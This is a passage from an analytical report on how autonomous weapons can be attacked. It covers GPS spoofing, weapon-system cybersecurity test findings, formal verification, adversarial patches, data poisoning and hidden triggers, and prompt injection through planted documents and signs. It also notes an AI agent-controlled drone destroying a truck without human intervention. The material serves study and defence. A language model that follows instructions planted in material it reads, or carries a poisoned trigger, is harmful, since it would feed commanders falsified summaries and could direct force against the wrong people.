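The office also studied the transponders that help crews tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and built tools to safely reproduce the effects of an attack in aircraft flying during exercises. False or missing transponder replies could influence whom a crew shoots at.

### Navigation signals

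A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny changes in timing move the computed position a long way. A spoofer can send false signals that at first match the timing of the genuine ones, increase their power until the receiver follows them, and then shift their timing gradually to avoid a sudden jump that the receiver might flag.

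Todd Humphreys and students from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, using the university's small unmanned helicopter. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues describe the trial in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (2014). While the helicopter hovered, the team sent false GPS signals from about 600 metres away that made it appear to be rising. The autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot took over before the helicopter hit the ground.

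The trial used the civilian GPS signal, which has a public format and carried no proof of origin. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are hard to forge, although an attacker may be able to record them and rebroadcast them after a delay. A weapon can also check its satellite position against inertial sensors, which track its acceleration and rotation. These sensors need no outside signal but become less accurate over time. To go unnoticed, a spoofer must also know the target's position and speed quite accurately.

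These limits matter for the most famous alleged case, that of an American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone that Iran displayed, largely intact, in December 2011. American officials confirmed that they had lost one, and President Obama asked for its return. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's communications and then fed it false positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. The 2012 trial shows that the method the engineer described can work against a civilian receiver, but neither government has released evidence, such as flight data, that would show whether it worked against this drone.

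### People with access

The Pentagon distinguishes an insider, who has an account and physical access, from a "near-sider", who can get close to the equipment without permission to use it, such as, in GAO's example, a visitor touring a warship. An insider may already have the passwords and know which alarms nobody checks, so an insider attack can do almost anything that attacks by other routes can. The main limits are the risk to the insider and rules that restrict each user to certain tasks or require two people for sensitive changes. In one assessment that GAO reviewed, a weapon system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or near-siders.

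People can also let an attacker in by accident, for example by plugging in an infected flash drive. Poor physical security can expose computers to attack too. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that teams carried out nine missions to test physical security during fiscal year 2025. They found weaknesses at multiple military facilities that would have let someone who got inside attack the computers.

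### What American testers found

For the 2018 study, GAO's auditors read military test teams' reports on selected weapons tested between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials, including staff from nine programme offices. The auditors did not attack any weapons themselves. They concluded that nearly all the major weapons programmes that underwent operational tests in those years had flaws that an enemy could use to endanger a mission.

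In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. One programme had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the team used the same flaws to take control again. The programme's officials blamed a contractor error.

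The testers also stayed hidden, which is more troubling for human control. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. When a team forced a system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. Another system's intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

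GAO chose the nine programme offices for variety, so these examples do not represent all American weapons. The weapons were still in development, and engineers may have fixed some flaws before troops received them. A test official told the auditors that guessing a password in nine seconds is not a good measure of overall security, since a determined enemy could spend months trying. GAO also left out details that would identify the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether "full control" would have let an attacker change a target or fire.

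Some programme officials objected that the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. Test organisations replied that this made up for their shortage of time. One test team in the study had only 41 hours with its system. The reply is persuasive when the attacker is a major power, whose spies could spend years collecting such information.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were testing more during development. Contractors have to deliver only what their contracts specify, but the contracts for three of the five programmes it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to issue guidance. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs, which would also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028.

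GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes had completed cybersecurity assessments before key events than a year earlier. Of 19 programmes on a pathway meant to deliver weapons quickly, four had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before leaving the pathway. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines planned to run two important cybersecurity tests after production had begun, when flaws are harder to fix.

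DOT&E rated 6 of 12 systems survivable in fiscal year 2025, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Survivability covers more than cyber threats, but the office attributed the shortfalls mainly to cyber weaknesses. The rise from 30 to 50 per cent may be chance, because the 2025 group was so small. If the long-run rate had not changed, a group of 12 would do at least this well about one time in eight.

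The Pentagon's "red teams", specialists who play the enemy, provide better evidence of progress. DOT&E, which supported more than 70 cyber assessment events during the year, observed that these teams were finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. Two years earlier it had found that defences at the edge of most networks worked well, but red teams who got past them usually succeeded.

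### What the tests leave unknown

The results for particular weapons are mostly classified because a list of unrepaired flaws would help an enemy. Outsiders see only totals and anonymous examples, so they cannot tell whether the worst flaws were in a payroll terminal or a missile's guidance system.

Testers also work under restrictions. Some networks and subsystems were off limits to them in fiscal year 2025. The tests in GAO's 2018 study generally did not attack special components such as industrial controllers and did not examine counterfeit parts, so they provide little evidence about the supply chain. In 2023 DOT&E reported that the military was moving classified data to commercial cloud services without being able to test the companies' own infrastructure independently. Red teams were also losing experienced staff. DOT&E had too little data to evaluate whether Cyber Command's combined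 system, which the United States uses to conduct cyber operations, could carry out its missions under attack.

Since then the Pentagon has cut the test office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, before recovering to 45 by January 2026. Posts in its cyber assessment programme fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees dropped from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff told GAO that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The public may also find it harder to follow the office's findings. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported that the office had removed links to annual reports going back 25 years. POGO put copies online.

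Most of these gaps hide flaws, so the published findings probably understate how many there are. But the number of flaws does not measure how likely a wrongful strike is, because an enemy would still have to find a flaw, reach it during a war and understand the weapon well enough to exploit the flaw. American reports are also a poor guide to other countries' weapons, and Russia and China publish nothing comparable.

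### Which defences have evidence behind them

Ordinary precautions, such as strong passwords and encrypting messages inside the weapon, would have stopped many of the attacks in GAO's 2018 study. In one system, a regular user could read an administrator's password as it crossed the internal network.

Repairing known flaws is harder in weapons than in office computers. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months. Such careful testing is reasonable, since a faulty update could bring down an aircraft. Some deployed weapons can receive software only when they return to particular places. A software company that releases an update also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a weapon that goes months without the repair becomes easier to attack.

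The Pentagon is relying heavily on "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device, even those already inside. DOT&E saw better results where commands had adopted parts of it, but had not yet seen a complete version. The evidence is observational, so better staff at those commands could also explain the results. Most major and rapid-delivery weapons programmes had no zero-trust strategy in 2026, according to GAO.

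A more ambitious defence is formal verification, which can remove whole classes of flaws by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Ordinary testing can try only a sample of inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion each second would need almost 600 years to test them all. A proof covers every input, provided that the specification describes what people need and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

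The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested the security of vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards describe the work in *The HACMS Program* (2017). A red team first showed that it could hijack an ordinary small quadcopter in flight. Engineers then rebuilt the software, partly in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. When the red team tried again with full access to the source code, it could not break in.

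The engineers next turned to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They relied on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers in Australia had already verified, instead of proving all of the helicopter's software correct. A kernel controls which programs may use which parts of a computer. The engineers put older, unverified software into compartments that seL4 kept separate.

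The red team started with control of one compartment. Kevin Hartnett reported in *Quanta Magazine* (*Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, 2016) that the team had six weeks and more access than real attackers could expect. It could not break out of the compartment or disrupt the flight controls.

This is the strongest public evidence that engineers can protect a military aircraft against intrusion, because skilled people tried to defeat the defence from a favourable position. However, the evidence comes from a few vehicles that were attacked for a limited time. A proof about a kernel also does not guarantee that the kernel's inputs are true. If the battery's munitions ran on seL4, an intruder who took over the camera software might be unable to seize the steering, but could still send the operator a false picture, and a spoofed navigation signal would still work.

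Verification has also remained rare because it takes so much work. Verifying seL4, which has only about 10,000 lines of code, took around 20 person-years, and every later change to the code may require changes to the proof.

### What AI changed in 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. The number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4 per cent of flaws, but with the total doubled, that leaves defenders facing about twice as many exploited flaws.

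Repairs have not kept up everywhere. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), but maintainers of open-source software often have fewer people. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck had reviewed the list and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the list does not show. The delay is likely to be worse for weapons, because a repaired library must go through months of testing before it reaches a missile.

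The same technology has made proofs much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described work with a partner, Theorem, in which its Claude model wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude found a bug and fixed it before completing the proof. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, but people still have to check that the property it proved is the one they wanted.

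The properties proved are narrower than overall security. For example, Claude proved that test programs for a library used with RISC-V processors, running one task at a time, could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors are among the most common ways for an intruder to take over a computer, so proving their absence in a munition's radio software would prevent one kind of attack. But a weapon's code usually belongs to a contractor and runs on special hardware, so the 123 libraries do not show how well the method would work there. To find out, the Pentagon could ask contractors for such proofs, which it would have to do in their contracts.

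## What weaknesses does machine learning add?

Even if engineers proved that a munition's software had no memory errors, an enemy might still fool the part that recognises targets. In older weapons, programmers wrote the rules for matching an image to a target. With machine learning, they give a program thousands of labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it labels most of them correctly. If the battery's target profile is a model of this kind, nobody has written down what counts as a launcher, and the model may rely on textures or backgrounds that happened to be common in the training pictures.

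An enemy can exploit this without breaking into anything, so a search for intruders will find nothing. One way is to change what is in front of the camera. The philosopher David Danks, in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, calls this "passive hacking" and gives the example of tape on a stop sign, which many self-driving systems would read as a speed limit. Another is to slip misleading examples into the training data.

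A decoy has to deceive people as well as computers, but an attack on machine learning can succeed with an image that any soldier would read correctly.

### How tiny changes add up

Let *x* be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let *f*(*x*) be the label the model gives it. An adversarial example is an altered image *x* + δ for which

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

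Here δ is the list of changes and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. If ε is small enough, a person cannot see the difference.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, for example, gives the model 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). In this example, the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the model classifies the image as "launcher" if the total is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, a hundredth of the full range.

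To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. (This ignores pixels already at black or white.) Each change lowers the score by 0.01 times the size of the weight, or 0.0001 on average. Over 10,000 pixels, that comes to 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the system no longer detects the launcher.

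Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller. A model can therefore work well despite dust and camera noise but fail when someone deliberately makes a change that is no larger.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, explains this weakness. Neural networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly when their inputs change slightly. An attacker can therefore calculate how the network's score responds to each pixel and shift every pixel in the direction that makes an error more likely.

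Researchers also study printed patches, because an attacker on a battlefield can't directly change the pixels inside a munition's camera. A patch can change a few pixels by any amount but leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

### The NIST classification

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of such attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive AI, such as systems that recognise objects in images, from generative AI, such as language models. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Three of the goals are the familiar ones of breaking availability, integrity or confidentiality (which it calls privacy). For generative AI it adds a fourth, misuse.

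| Attack | What the attacker does | What might happen in the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters what a finished model receives, as with an adversarial example | The munition overlooks a launcher, or takes a bus for one |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data | The model performs badly in general, or on targets the enemy chose |
| Backdoor | Trains a hidden trigger into the model | The munition ignores any launcher that carries a certain mark |
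| Model extraction | Queries the model to build a copy | The enemy can rehearse evasion on the copy |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads | A planning assistant follows the enemy's instructions |

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

To poison the battery's model, an enemy has to get pictures into its training set. This may not be hard, because many pictures of enemy launchers will show launchers that the enemy chose to display. The enemy could apply Rona's misimprinting to the model by painting a white stripe on its launchers for every parade and exercise. The model may then learn to identify launchers by the stripe, and painting over it in wartime would hide them.

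A hidden trigger is harder to notice. The attacker adds to the training data a few pictures of launchers that carry a particular mark, and labels them as lorries. The trained model scores well in tests because nobody tests it on marked launchers, and it fails only when the enemy puts the mark on its launchers in battle.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which anyone can add to. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger word that made models of every size tested produce gibberish. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and producing gibberish is much simpler than leaving one brigade out of every summary, for example.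 The study still undermines the assumption that a bigger training set dilutes the effect of poisoned documents.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. ExecutiveGov cites research showing that popular chatbots refer to websites linked to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites intended to get AI models to repeat propaganda. The Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through the GenAI.mil platform, so it depends partly on training data it did not collect.

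### Printed patterns seen from the air

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a printed pattern can hide a vehicle from software that analyses aerial images. In one, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a detector called YOLOv3 with full knowledge of how it worked. When they digitally added a patch to car roofs in the images, the detector's average precision, which reflects both how well it finds vehicles and how well it avoids false alarms, fell from 56 to 6 per cent.

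The researchers attribute the fall in precision mainly to the optimised pattern, but their control test weakens that claim. A random patch in the same place cut precision to 20 per cent, so covering the roof alone could account for about 36 of the 50 points lost. The detector's confidence scores support the claim better, since the optimised patch reduced them by 73 per cent and the random one by 29 per cent.

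Woo and Lee present results on printed patches, which they credit to earlier work. When filmed from about 40 metres up, roof patches cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. In a car park filmed by a drone at about 60 metres, the range was 21 to 75 per cent. Strips laid around the car reduced confidence the most in the digital test, but on the street they worked less well than roof patches. Lower confidence hides a vehicle only if the score falls below the level at which the software reports a detection.

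*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) limited the attack to colours that one particular printer could reproduce and to the flat space available on a vehicle. In simulated images taken from almost directly overhead, the decal worked against one vehicle-outlining model 69 per cent of the time at 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 per cent of the time above 50 metres. It never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees off the vertical. Against four models that draw boxes around vehicles, it did at most 2.6 percentage points better than an ordinary decal of the same size.

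The same study shows why a single decal often fails. Patterns tailored to individual images succeeded on all 24 images that the researchers tried, but a printable pattern that had to work for every vehicle and viewpoint succeeded on only 42 per cent of them. Soldiers would need the second kind, because they have to apply the decal before anyone knows where the drone will be.

The team then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. None of 21 attempts within that range worked, but that is too few to rule out the 12 per cent success rate found in simulation. Even if the true rate were 13.3 per cent, 21 failures in a row would happen one time in twenty. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that it would take around a hundred pairs of photographs to settle whether the physical and simulated rates differ, and they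 make no claims about full-size vehicles outdoors.

### Would this work in combat?

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, makes the most detailed case that such attacks would not work in the field. The researchers drove a Jeep with printed patches around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the three models under attack. Digital patches had reduced detection almost to zero. The printed patches caused the models to make errors at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the pattern became too small for the camera to resolve.

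The team reasoned that, because surveillance aircraft fly so high, a patch might have to be the size of a football field. An army that wants to hide a launcher has cheaper methods. Video also helps the defender. The team calculated that even a patch that worked on 99 per cent of frames would let the software identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That figure overstates the defender's advantage because it treats each frame as an independent chance to identify the vehicle. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next.

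Zhang and colleagues also argue that attackers would struggle to learn enough about the model, but their own laboratory experiment gives this only limited support. On a standard set of small images, the model's accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about it. When the attacker had to build a substitute model from different data and guessed the design wrongly, accuracy still fell to 18 per cent. They caution that the experiment was simple, and a real attacker would also have to collect and label military imagery. But an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition may obtain the model itself.

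Critics reply that an enemy has strong reasons to keep trying. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, calls confidence that such attacks are impractical "almost certainly unwarranted" in defence. Armies want to send robots into the most dangerous places, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, adds that attacking these systems often takes less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training them. One successful attack could also be repeated against many weapons. Kerstin Vignard pointed out in the United Nations research paper *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) that a software vulnerability may exist in every weapon of the same class.

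RAND's argument is the stronger one on hiding vehicles from distant aircraft, but it applies less well to weapons that fly close to the ground, because a patch looks bigger as they approach. A munition diving at 50 metres a second covers the last 30 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a patch would probably take effect too late to save the launcher. A small drone searching among buildings, however, may spend minutes within that distance.

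RAND's experiments also tested only concealment. RAND left the opposite attack, in which a pattern makes software report a target that isn't there, for later work. If the model mistakes a bus for a launcher, an operator who must approve each strike may notice, since the bus still looks like a bus. A munition that needs no approval would attack the bus. When a pattern conceals a real target, the operator can't correct the error because the munition never sends the picture.

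### Text that misdirects a language model

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it may treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a document or write it on a sign. The attacker does not have to calculate pixel values or rely on a pattern too fine for a distant camera to capture, but the words must be legible.

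Armed forces already use such models to inform decisions about force. In May, CBS News (2026) watched American troops in an exercise in Morocco use Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing battlefield data. According to its sources, operators used Anthropic's Claude to query the data in plain English. One officer estimated that a decision which took three minutes would have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target. If staff fed captured documents into such a system, an enemy could plant instructions in them to omit a certain unit, and the commander would get a fluent summary with that unit missing.

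In another test, language models took actions as well as giving advice. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that the company Scout AI gave a mission to a model with more than 100 billion parameters, which passed tasks to smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones. One drone found and blew up an unoccupied truck without human intervention during the mission. The company expected the system to need at least another year before it was ready to deploy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

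*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on models that interpret camera images and decide what a vehicle should do. The method searched for wording and appearance that would work across many views of a scene. The attacker could query the model and knew its standing instructions, but not its weights. In simulation or on recorded images, the best attacks succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8 per cent against a driving system and 72.8 per cent against a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time. The sign's design mattered as well as its wording, since the same word failed in one design and worked in another.

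These attacks lost much less effectiveness between the computer and physical tests than the aerial patches did. However, the physical test used a small research vehicle and involved no soldiers who might have noticed a strange sign.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) describes tests of simple defences against 20 written messages meant to hijack robots that sort objects. Warning the model in its instructions was 75 to 100 per cent effective, depending on the model, and a second checking stage was 85 to 100 per cent effective. Blanking out all text in the image stopped every attack, but it also prevents the robot from reading labels and signs. For a military vehicle, these might include a minefield warning or the word "ambulance".

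### What defences cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers repeatedly find the small change to a training image that most increases the model's error, then train the model to label the altered image correctly. Aleksander Madry and colleagues tested this method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). An ordinary network labelled 95 per cent of clean test images correctly but only about 4 per cent under attack. The adversarially trained network labelled 46 per cent correctly under attack, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 87 per cent.

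The loss of accuracy is smaller when defenders know exactly which attack to expect. Zhang and colleagues simulated placing small metal reflectors on vehicles to spoil radar images, and this cut a recognition model's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. After retraining on such images, the model scored 56 per cent. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the US Army similarly trains its target-recognition models on images from varied environments so that they can find camouflaged vehicles, and it plans a live flight test in Arizona. But an enemy can choose a trick that the training did not include.

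Other defences can backfire. The RAND team tried keeping spare models in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use. To build them, the team split the training data three ways, which left each model weaker. Under the same attack, these models were 10 to 12 per cent accurate, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way made attacks less effective but reduced accuracy on normal images by 20 per cent.

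Combining sensors is more promising, because paint that confuses a camera does not necessarily alter a radar echo or a radio transmission. The extra sensors add weight and expense, which matter on a small expendable aircraft. The software also needs a rule for when sensors disagree. If any one sensor can report a target, hiding becomes harder, but deceiving a single sensor can create a false target. Requiring all of them to agree makes false targets rarer but hiding easier. A force that cares most about avoiding wrongful strikes should require agreement before an attack and accept that it will miss some launchers.

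Some methods can guarantee that small changes to an image will not alter its classification. In the linear example, no permitted change can move the score by more than 1.0, so an image that scores 1.2 is safe. For neural networks such limits are much harder to calculate. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had a network classify many noisy copies of each picture and took the most common answer. On a large collection of everyday photographs, they could guarantee a correct answer for 49 per cent of images, with very high statistical confidence, against changes below a small fixed size. The guarantee would not cover a larger change, such as a bright sticker, or a new object, such as a plywood launcher.

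### GARD and SABER

DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. According to DARPA (2019), existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance, and the agency wanted ones that would also work against new methods. GARD produced Armory, a public testbed where researchers can test defences against known attacks, and further developed an existing software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (DARPA (2021)). Matt Turek of DARPA said that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools (DefenseScoop (2024)). The programme was due to wind down that fiscal year.

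Commanders could not tell from state-of-the-art defences how exposed their own weapons were. Describing its later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), DARPA writes that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown" (DARPA's *SABER*). SABER is meant to create a model red team to attack ground and air systems that forces could deploy within one to three years.

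The program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data and communications around it. The program is planned to last about two years, with four exercises on unmanned ground vehicles over nine months and then a similar round with drones. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

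These exercises could supply evidence that cannot come from tests on die-cast cars and a single Jeep, at least for vehicles and drones that recognise objects. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models from the scenarios, so the red team will not test the kind of model that soldiers used to question Maven in Morocco.

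## Does the danger of hacking count against autonomous weapons?

Most of the weapons that American testers broke into were under human control. The security flaws in those weapons count against autonomous weapons in particular only if autonomy makes a successful cyberattack more likely or its consequences worse.

### Klincewicz's argument from complex software

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, answers a well-known case in favour of autonomous weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that frightened, exhausted or angry soldiers sometimes commit war crimes, and that machines would not. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each intended attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them. If it worked, armies might have a duty to replace soldiers with machines.

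Klincewicz's reply has four premises:

1. To fight lawfully, an autonomous weapon must solve the frame problem and the representation problem.
2. Only very complex software could solve them.
3. Complex software contains flaws that let intruders take control.
4. The harm that hijacked weapons would do outweighs the benefit of weapons that always obey.

He concludes that obedience cannot justify deploying them.

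The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision without first going through all the facts that don't. Klincewicz explains it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to get a battery out of a room that contains a bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and destroys the robot and the battery. The designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its actions before it moves. The bomb explodes just after this robot has worked out that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last model can separate relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes. A weapon built like these robots would either shoot rashly or never finish calculating.

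The representation problem is how a machine's internal symbols come to stand for things in the world. Dennett's robots already have a symbol that means "wagon", but a weapon has to get from a camera image to a symbol for "civilian" or "fighter dressed as a civilian". In one of Arkin's examples, an unmanned aircraft considers attacking a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. Klincewicz objects that the example leaves out the hard part, because the aircraft has somehow identified all of these before the ethical governor runs.

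### Do the premises hold?

The first premise fits the machine Arkin imagined, which would judge for itself whether an attack was lawful. Many autonomous weapons do much less. A commander who sends the battery's munitions over empty desert for half an hour has already settled most of the legal questions, and the munitions only have to recognise launchers. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) judged that forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few such settings, for example against undersea military vehicles, where there are no civilians.

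Learned models have also weakened the premise. Dennett's robots get stuck because they deduce consequences one at a time from written rules. A neural network has already learned which features usually matter, and it produces an answer after a fixed amount of arithmetic. A current language model, asked how to rescue Dennett's battery, will mention the bomb straight away, although this is a poor test because the story is probably in its training data. Klincewicz knew that networks might escape the problem but regarded them as a promise for the future, which was reasonable in 2015. Today there is good reason to doubt that a model can reliably pick out what is relevant when an enemy is trying to mislead it, because the painted stripes and hidden instructions described earlier can fool such models.

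The second premise has changed more. Klincewicz expected designers to write a separate search program for each kind of situation, such as a hostage-taking or a fight in dense forest. A more ethical weapon would then need more code and have more bugs, which he called a tragic irony. With a learned model, engineers can improve the weapon's judgement by retraining the model, which changes the weights and may add no code. The weapon still needs an operating system, camera drivers and software libraries, and these can be enormous, but a less ethical weapon needs them too.

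The link between complexity and flaws is well supported. Scharre cites studies that found 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of ordinary commercial code, and 0.1 to 0.5 after the most rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the best rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most errors are useless to an intruder, however. Complexity is also not unique to autonomous weapons, since the F-35 has a pilot. Engineers can put the complex parts in compartments around a small verified kernel, as they did with Boeing's helicopter.

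Klincewicz goes further and predicts that if states deploy such weapons, hackers will hijack them. His examples don't establish this, since the militants in Iraq watched the drones' video feeds but never steered the drones, and the loss of the RQ-170 remains unexplained.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Klincewicz admits in a note that he assumes hacked weapons would do more harm than undisciplined soldiers, and that this comparison needs a more rigorous defence. Such a defence would require estimates of how often hijackings would succeed, how many weapons each would involve and how many war crimes the machines would otherwise prevent. Nobody has good figures for any of these. Even if all four premises were true, they would remove only one reason for building the weapons. A government might still want them because they are fast or cheap.

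Klincewicz's worry about obedience does not depend on the frame problem. A machine that always obeys orders will also obey an intruder's. Scharre points out that soldiers who heard a radio order to attack their own side would probably take it for a clumsy enemy trick, and would dismiss target coordinates that matched their own base. A munition would fly to those coordinates unless its programmers had foreseen the case.

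### One flaw in a hundred weapons

Scharre puts more weight on how much damage a failure causes than on how often weapons fail. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts to go wrong until a person stops it. This depends on its warhead, ammunition, range and speed, and on how long people take to react.

Two weapons that home in on radar show the difference. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its crew may be unable to call it back. If both mistook civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to find a civilian radar. Each can destroy only a single target, but an autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it had used them all.

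Scharre then adds up the damage that all weapons of the same type in use at one time could do, because they probably all have the same flaws. Soldiers make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. Scharre fears that a fleet of identical weapons could cause "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of them attack their own side.

In a force of 100 weapons, each weapon might have an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes it attack the wrong thing. Alternatively, all 100 might share a single possible fault, which has a 1 per cent chance of appearing and affects every weapon if it does. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but the chance that no weapon fails is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) when the faults are separate and 99 per cent when the fault is shared.

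| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The two forces can differ in how dangerous they are even though their averages are equal. An army can absorb the loss of one munition in each campaign, but 100 munitions turning around at once could open a gap in the front or bring another country into the war. The difference matters less if one counts only victims, because one death in each of a hundred campaigns and a hundred deaths in one of them come to the same total.

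The force with the shared fault also looks safer until it fails. It would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten campaigns without an incident, while a force with separate faults would almost certainly have several. The shared fault is more dangerous if an enemy knows about it, because the enemy can choose when to trigger it.

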